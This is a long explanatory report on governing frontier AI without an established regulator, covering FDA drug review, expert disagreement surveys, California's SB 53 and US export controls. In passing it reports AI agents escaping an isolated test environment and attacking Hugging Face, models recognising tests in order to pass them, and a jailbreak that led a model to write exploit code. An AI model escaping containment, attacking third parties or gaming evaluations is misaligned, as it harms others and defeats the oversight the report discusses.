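# Governing frontier AI without an established regulator: how governments turn conflicting expert advice into binding rules

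## What a regulator does with expert advice, and what is missing for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few private companies develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the models now solve complex problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Governments are asking experts what the law should require of the developers, and the experts disagree.

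In many other fields, a government with conflicting expert advice can pass it to an incumbent regulator, an agency that already has a legal mandate, staff and enforcement powers over a technology when a new question arises. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is that agency for medicines in the United States. Most countries, including the United States, have no such agency for frontier AI.

An agency of this kind can issue a binding rule, which is a legal requirement that a court or regulator can penalise someone for breaking. By contrast, in September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company can abandon the accord without breaking the law, though it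 may be embarrassed.

### Adviser, tester, standard-setter, regulator

Discussions of AI oversight often treat these four jobs as one. An adviser gives an opinion. FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) describes the function of one panel of outside experts as providing "advice and recommendations", which the agency is free to ignore. A tester examines a product and reports what it does. The US Commerce Department's CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do this for AI models.

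A standard-setter writes down what careful practice looks like, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done in its framework for managing AI risk. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary from the think tank Brookings, called the framework a sensible minimum but noted that it was voluntary. Only a regulator can require, forbid and punish, so a government can have excellent advisers, testers and standard-setters and still have nobody who can order a company not to release a model.

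### The links between advice and a binding rule

Drug regulation is a convenient place to see what has to exist before an expert's opinion can change what a company must do.

Somebody has to be under a legal duty to decide. Since 1962, US law has given the government 180 days from the filing of a new drug application to either approve it or offer the applicant a hearing. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, looked at 48 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 and reported in *FDA Drug Review Timeline Transparency; Statement of Policy* that 38 had taken longer than 180 days from submission. The average was about 274 days. The department added that many of the delays may have been justified, since the agency often had questions that the applicant had to answer. Even though the deadline is often missed, it prevents the agency from setting an application aside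 indefinitely because its experts disagree.

The regulator also needs the power to demand information. The *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code requires an applicant to submit "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. When no one is applying for approval, agencies need other tools. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studied the FDA as a possible model for regulating AI, lists subpoenas and civil investigative demands, which can compel documents and testimony. It also points to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, which can study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

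Documents are of little use without staff who can judge them. The FDA has its own statisticians and neurology reviewers, who can rerun a company's analysis and tell the company if it is wrong. Such staff are expensive, and it matters who pays for them. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, under terms the agency negotiates with the industry every five years. The institute treats this as a warning about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

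A regulator also has a procedure for weighing evidence. For a single drug, this can include a public meeting of outside advisers. Most US agencies make general rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. They publish a draft, take comments and issue a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. This process, called rulemaking, gives people who disagree a place to argue, keeps a written record of their arguments and ends in a decision.

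The FDA's authority to decide comes from a single sentence of the drug statute, which bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. If the FDA does nothing, the drug stays off the market, so the company has a strong reason to answer the agency's questions. Where no approval is required, a product goes on sale unless an official has grounds to stop it and is willing to act, so the company has an incentive not to answer.

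Finally, enforcement has to survive in court, which has become harder in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Two years earlier, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle a question of vast economic and political significance. The AI Now Institute concludes that a law creating an AI agency should expressly give the agency power to interpret the law's terms and resolve major questions. It concedes that this could still fail if a court found that Congress had delegated too much.

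### A worked example: aducanumab

The FDA has all six links, and in 2021 it used them to make one of its most criticised decisions in years.

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid beta plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 after an independent committee judged that they were unlikely to succeed. In a later analysis, Study 302 appeared to show a benefit and Study 301 did not. Biogen applied for approval in July 2020. On November 6, the FDA put four questions to its advisory committee of outside experts. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) gives the votes.

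| Question to the advisers (shortened) | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, an early-phase trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

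The bottom row is the near-unanimous rejection that people remember. The row above it turned out to matter more.

The FDA still had to answer the application. Because the drug is a biologic, its target date came from the user-fee system rather than the 180-day rule. NeurologyLive reports that the agency moved this date from March 7 to June 7, 2021, after Biogen submitted more data and analyses. On April 7, an internal FDA council took an unfavourable view of ordinary approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, a separate legal route for drugs that treat serious diseases. Under this route, a company need not yet show that patients do better. It must show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurable stand-in such as a laboratory or scan result, in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.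 If it cannot confirm it, the FDA may begin proceedings to withdraw the drug, as FDA's *Aducanumab (marketed as Aduhelm) Information* explains.

On June 7 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval, with plaque reduction as the surrogate. Dunn (2021), the head of the agency's neuroscience office, explained the reasoning in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a memorandum to the committee's chair. The advisers had found the evidence of clinical benefit too uncertain, but accelerated approval exists for drugs where some uncertainty about clinical benefit remains. This is a reasonably sound reading of the statute. The agency approved the drug on a different argument from the one the advisers had rejected.

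Nobody had asked the advisers about the other argument, that removing amyloid plaque predicts slower decline. According to House Energy and Commerce Democrats, the meeting's transcript shows the FDA telling the committee that it was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Outside neurologists could have helped assess that argument, but the agency settled the question without them. Three committee members resigned, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

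*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months and then granted accelerated approval after three weeks of review. Over one year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, some of them undocumented. They wrote the advisers' briefing document together, although the agency's own statisticians had doubts about the data. The FDA's internal review found no evidence that the contacts before the application were inappropriate, but it concluded that a joint document was the wrong approach when the agency's offices disagreed.

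The FDA narrowed the drug's label within a month, but much of the correction came from outside the agency. Several large hospitals declined to offer the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial. Biogen (2024) announced that it was dropping both the drug and the trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or efficacy, so the trial never settled whether the drug worked.

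Aducanumab was not entirely a one-off. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three. The FDA had granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. The inspector general asked the agency to define when it must consult its internal council on such approvals. The FDA did not agree, and the recommendation was closed unimplemented in May 2026.

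An established regulator must therefore make a decision regardless of what its advisers say, though it may decide badly. Even in a case this bad, the obligation to decide had some value. The investigators could work through more than 500,000 pages because an identifiable agency had made a dated decision under a known statute, and they could say which of its own procedures the agency had broken.

### Why no incumbent arose for frontier AI

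A drug enters the market when a company starts to sell it for a disease, but a general-purpose model has no equally obvious point of entry, and it is hard to say which companies are in the AI business. The AI Now Institute points out that if every company that builds AI for internal use counts, then Walmart is an AI company, while many other firms buy a model and adapt it. Regulators can set a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, as an earlier US executive order did at 10^26 operations. The institute objected that this threshold was just above the largest model of the time and so covered nothing then in use. It also argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, which a computing threshold cannot measure.

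The US government already divides its work on AI by use. The FDA looks at AI in medical devices, the FTC at AI in scams, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission at AI in hiring. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made the case for this approach in 2023: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The approach is probably enough for a fraudulent phone call or a biased hiring tool. But no sector agency is responsible for a model before someone has put it to a particular use, and a capacity for cyberattacks doesn't belong to any one sector.

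Private development made it easier for governments to go without an established regulator for frontier AI. Companies trained the models, so the expertise and records built up inside those companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, concluded from this in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right, and said he would rather the companies set the boundaries. Brookings replied that online platforms had set their own boundaries for 20 years and that the resulting harms were well known.

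OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable systems, and two days later two senators introduced a bill for a digital regulator. Nine days after his testimony, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's draft law. He was right that "the details really matter." Licensing, for instance, can protect the companies that already hold licences by raising costs for newcomers, which Brookings thought might explain why the leading firms liked the idea. More than three years after his testimony, Congress is still arguing over what an AI regulator should look like.

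### What Washington lacks in December 2026

No federal law requires any agency to decide whether a frontier model may be released, but the executive branch can intervene when it chooses to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how it did so in June. The Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which then had to cut off access to its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

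The federal government mostly depends on AI companies' consent to get information from them. It can use subpoenas and FTC studies, as it can with any other company, but no federal requirement matches the drug applicant's duty to hand over full reports before selling. The White House's SI Force, set up to deal with superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, but it is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the date. The government is perhaps least lacking in staff, since CAISI tests frontier models, though only by agreement with their developers.

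There is very little procedure for regulating frontier AI. The June restrictions came out of private talks, without anything like the public meeting and recorded votes on aducanumab. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency action.

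The administration is using export controls to decide which AI models Americans may use, although Congress did not write them for that purpose. An agency that tried to build a permanent licensing system on an old statute would invite the objections that succeeded in *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia v. EPA*. Three bills now before Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the missing authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observes that the strictest bill, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

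The European Union is an exception. Its AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under it.

A government without an established regulator has no user-fee agreement with industry to undo and no habit of drafting documents jointly with the companies it oversees. It also has nobody responsible for starting the work. This could allow better rules than an existing regulator would have written, or it could leave nobody able to write them.

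## Working out what the experts disagree about

The FDA approved aducanumab on an argument that it had never put to its advisers. A government without a regulator has to decide for itself what to ask experts, usually with less practice. Experts on frontier AI may disagree about what today's models do, what later models will do, how much risk people should accept, or whether a proposed law would work. More evidence can settle some of these disagreements but not others, so a legislature that orders another study should know which kind it is dealing with.

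### Four kinds of disagreement

Facts about present systems are the easiest to settle, as long as somebody has access to the systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This settled whether AI agents can coordinate an attack, but the investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it.

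Some disputes that look factual are about what words mean. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. They were all looking at roughly the same products, so more testing probably won't resolve their disagreement, but a narrower definition might.

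Experts' forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but often too late to help. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's predictions of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened. This result helps in judging these experts, but legislators voting in 2027 won't be able to check a forecast for 2050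 first.

Evidence can't settle a disagreement about values, such as whether AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25 percent of people in the AI industry said yes, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to want companies to get the creator's explicit permission. Experts can explain the consequences of each choice, but legislators, not experts, have the standing to say whose interests should come first.

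Whether a policy would work is partly a factual question, but most of the evidence comes after someone has tried it. Until then, the same event can support either side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had recently chosen to withhold Mythos. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

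### The main positions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about how the technology will develop.

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", so his 10 percent is best read as a refusal to rule the outcome out. In March, Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that "it is not acceptable to deploy dangerous models" that could evade human control, and that such models were on the horizon. The first claim is a value judgement and the second is a forecast, so a legislator could accept either one without the other.

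Others think the danger is closer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the US government's testing centre in 2024, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case on the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Because hospitals, courts and firms change their routines slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades and people to stay in control through ordinary means. They want governments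 to gather evidence and make society more resilient. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed organizations, which they think would concentrate power and fail badly if the technology leaked. They and Hinton disagree about whether a very capable system would still be held to the pace of the institutions around it.

LeCun argues that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a proper model of the physical world. He left Meta to build systems that learn differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts language models and wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. The speed of progress in 2026 has made this position harder to hold, but 52.4 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Legislators can infer little about policy from such forecasts. LeCun opposed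 California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, in 2024, whereas Marcus asked for safety reviews before wide release when he appeared with Sam Altman at the May 2023 Senate hearing.

The heads of the laboratories have moved closer to Hinton's position. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, and Altman agreed with him. Amodei had already put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. His preferred remedy relies heavily on coordination, first among companies and then among countries. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought this could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction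 at about half. He told Reuters that the companies overstate how much this is a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own.

Irving and Amodei both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about what a company can do under competition. A government could learn more about that from the companies' finances and plans than from another risk estimate by either man.

### The spread in numbers

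Surveys are a check on the views of famous people, but they have their own problems, mostly to do with exactly what respondents were asked.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the models people are now arguing about. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. The surveyors think the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, since those companies now publish less.

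Researchers in the survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, down from 2047 a year earlier. When asked when machines could automate every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The surveyors are not sure why this is 56 years later than the date for tasks, since an occupation consists of tasks. Anyone who quotes only one of these two forecasts to a legislature is favoring one side of the disagreement, perhaps unknowingly.

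FRI's panel used a stricter test of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

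The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the headline newspapers are likely to use, "experts expect AGI by 2050", would be wrong. For someone who gives AGI only an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8), sometime between 2050 and 2065. The question also concerns what the panel will say about AI, which is slightly different from what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had blurred this distinction.

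Estimates of harm vary even more, partly because each survey defines catastrophe differently. The surveys include those by AI Impacts and FRI, as well as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts from 37 countries by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the study's definition of catastrophe and main results.

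| Survey | What counts as the harm | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median expert, by 2030: 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid. By 2100: 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
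| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median expert 62%, median superforecaster 70%, median member of the public 35% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |

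In FRI's "slow" world, AI is only a capable assistant, while in its "rapid" world AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030. The same panel's estimate for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale, so their forecasts depend partly on how they expect the legislators seeking their advice to act.

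Experts who give similar odds of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower, although about half of the researchers had put the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment at 10 percent or more. They agreed more about safety research, which 72 percent wanted to expand.

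### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments can't wait for experts to resolve all of these disagreements. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about risks comes slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks.

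The dilemma starts with gaps in the science. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it produced a given answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model may pass only because it recognised the test. For commercial reasons, developers also withhold some of what they know.

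Two further problems would remain even with good evidence. Competition rewards companies for releasing early, while much of the harm falls on other people and liability law is unclear. Government institutions are also slow to adapt. Bengio and colleagues treat these as separate causes, which matters when choosing a remedy. Funding more research would help with the science but wouldn't change what a company gains by releasing first.

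The report is subject to the delay it describes. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. The Hugging Face attack came five months after the report's publication. The agents did not escape permanently, so the attack doesn't disprove that conclusion, but a legislator who relied on the report in August was reading about an earlier generation of models.

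### A worked example

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how two experts can disagree enormously about a risk and still agree on a law.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. One expert puts its probability at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. A legislature is considering two measures. Mandatory incident reporting would cost $20 million and remove 5 percent of the risk, while licensing would cost $20 billion and remove 40 percent. The expected benefit of each measure is the cost of the disaster times its probability times the share of the risk the measure removes.

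| | Expert who says 10% | Expert who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no new rule | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected benefit of reporting (cost: $20 million) | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Expected benefit of licensing (cost: $20 billion) | $40 billion | $400 million |

Both experts should favour reporting. They disagree about licensing, which one values at twice its cost and the other at a fiftieth of its cost.

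A measure pays for itself if the probability of disaster is higher than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster were otherwise certain. For reporting, that threshold is $20 million divided by $50 billion, or 0.04 percent. For licensing, it is $20 billion divided by $400 billion, or 5 percent. To decide on licensing, the legislature only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 5 percent, which is still hard but much easier than finding the true probability.

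The result depends on both experts accepting that licensing would cut the risk by 40 percent. If it cut the risk by only 10 percent, the break-even probability would rise to 20 percent, and even the more worried expert should oppose it. Public debate is much more about the probability of disaster than about how much licensing would reduce it, though both matter equally here.

The calculation also compares only totals, ignoring who pays and who is protected. It gives no value to what a government would learn from incident reports, which might change both experts' estimates and therefore the answer on licensing a year later. The cost of licensing should include useful products that arrive late or never, any advantage that licences give to established companies, and development that moves abroad, but nobody has good figures for these. The two measures might also overlap. A price of $1 trillion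 makes no sense for human extinction, from which nobody could recover. People who fear extinction may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, and how much more depends on their values.

### Who sorts the advice

When no agency is responsible for sorting out expert disagreements, the work falls to whoever takes it up. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with labour and civil-rights leaders. The forums exposed senators to a range of opinion, but no participant was required to decide anything. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the discussions. It left legislation to the existing committees, and no comprehensive law followed. AP reports that, as of December 2026, lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate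 committee to bring the discussion together.

Commissioned reports are slower and usually better. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Hinton and Narayanan both served as senior advisers, and Kapoor was in the writing group, so people with very different expectations worked on one description of the evidence. The tradeoff was that the report recommends no particular policy, so somebody else has to turn the description into a rule.

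The person who decides which questions matter is often a company executive, because the companies hold most of the expertise, and their advantage may grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at leading laboratories and universities, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep the systems with the most advanced coding or research skills increasingly for internal use. An official would then have to ask the developer what the system can do, and the developer has an interest in the answer. Executives are good witnesses about their own models, but they shouldn't also decide which questions matter.

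### California's working group

California came closer than Washington to a method that works without a regulator. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of the largest models to follow safety protocols and undergo audits, and to make them liable for some failures. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported the bill, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, publicly opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how they were used.

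He then asked three people to lead an expert group on what the state should do instead: Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Newsom had picked a prominent opponent of the bill he had just vetoed and neither of its two most famous supporters, so the group looked like a way to drop the issue.

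*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in final form on June 17, 2025, after a draft in March and about three weeks of public comment. It took no position on any particular bill and did not try to settle whether catastrophe was likely. It argued that evidence for policy includes modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened, which removed the main excuse for waiting. To produce more evidence, it recommended public disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, independent evaluation and a system for reporting adverse events. It also advised the state to keep its thresholds for coverage under review as the technology changed.

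These measures resemble the cheap one in the worked example. Someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely can support them, and the measures give everyone better information for the next argument.

Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the final report, he amended it to follow the group's advice on disclosure and incident reporting, citing the report as his basis. The bill also required independent audits, but lawmakers removed this requirement in September, shortly before the final votes. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Its opening findings cite the working group.

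The experts' report probably mattered most as political cover. Wiener could say he was following a group the governor had chosen, and Newsom could sign the bill without reversing himself. But the final law left out the audits the experts had advised, which would have let outsiders check what companies disclosed.

### Detecting selective hearing

A government can consult many experts and still hear only what suits it. This is often visible from outside.

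The first thing to check is how the experts were chosen. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving's coin-flip estimate of extinction comes from these interviews, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Because Palisade disclosed this, the interviews are useful evidence of what some insiders think, but a legislative hearing that called the same experts without disclosing how they were chosen would mislead people.

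The next step is to compare the witnesses' views with a wider survey, paying attention to how the questions are worded. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. An official could quote this figure to suggest that researchers aren't worried, or the AI Impacts median of 10 percent to suggest that they are terrified. Both figures can be right, since a person may take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while fewer than half had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

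Experts' views also vary with who employs them. In the interviews with 25 researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than people at the frontier laboratories were. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when overpromising had given the field a bad name. Laboratory staff see newer systems, but they also work for companies whose value depends on rapid progress. A panel drawn entirely from one group will lean in a predictable direction, and it is easy to see from a witness list when the other group is missing.

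It also helps to check whether an official has quoted only part of an expert's view. An official who cites Marcus on the limits of language models as a reason to leave the industry alone should have to explain why Marcus also wants safety reviews. Likewise, Hinton's 10 percent estimate does not by itself support any particular bill.

The most revealing comparison is between the experts' advice and the law that follows. Anyone can make this comparison in California, because the working group published a draft and a final report and the legislature kept every version of the bill. It quickly shows that audits were left out of the law. Schumer's forums met in private and left no public transcript, so outsiders cannot tell which experts the senators ignored.

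## Acting through existing powers and voluntary agreements

Schumer's forums led to no comprehensive law, so the US government had no AI statute to use in June 2026, when it decided to end foreigners' access to two new models. It used export controls instead. The executive branch can also adapt other old laws, or ask companies to cooperate without any law. Both approaches are much faster than legislation, and both give whoever is in office a lot of discretion.

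### Three laws written for other purposes

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair competition. In 1938 it extended the Federal Trade Commission Act to "unfair or deceptive" practices that hurt consumers. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The Act covers most businesses, so the FTC could pursue an AI laboratory that advertised safety tests it had never run.

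On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC can compel documents, so the investigation is one of the few ways the federal government can learn about a laboratory's practices without the laboratory's consent. But the FTC Act gives the agency no say before a company releases a product. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It must first obtain an order, and can fine the company only if it violates that order. The agency can ask a court for an injunction sooner, but it would have to show harm to consumers, a test poorly suited to a model that helps a foreign state attack a power grid.

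The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of private ones, pay for extra production, and collect information about industries that national defence depends on. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the information power to make developers report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. This requirement was the closest the United States has come to a general duty on developers to inform the government, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Because the Act is designed to get things made, it is a poor tool for keeping a finished model off the market. Most of it also expires unless Congress renews it.

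Export controls can keep a product off the market, or at least away from foreigners. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department restricts the transfer of civilian goods, software and technology that could help a foreign military. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this with public rules and a list of controlled items, which companies need a licence to export. But BIS can also write privately to a single company to require a licence for a particular product, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker NVIDIA about sales to China.

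The export law also sets unusually few procedural limits. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most decisions made under the law from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS can therefore act without publishing a draft or taking comments, and a company can't bring the usual lawsuit claiming a decision was arbitrary. The company can still argue that BIS went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but such cases are harder to win.

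The law covers only exports, so in principle it shouldn't apply to a model that only Americans use. But nearly every commercial model has foreign users, and the laboratories employ many foreign nationals, whose access to controlled technology can count as an export even when they work in California.

### How Washington took two models offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

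Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

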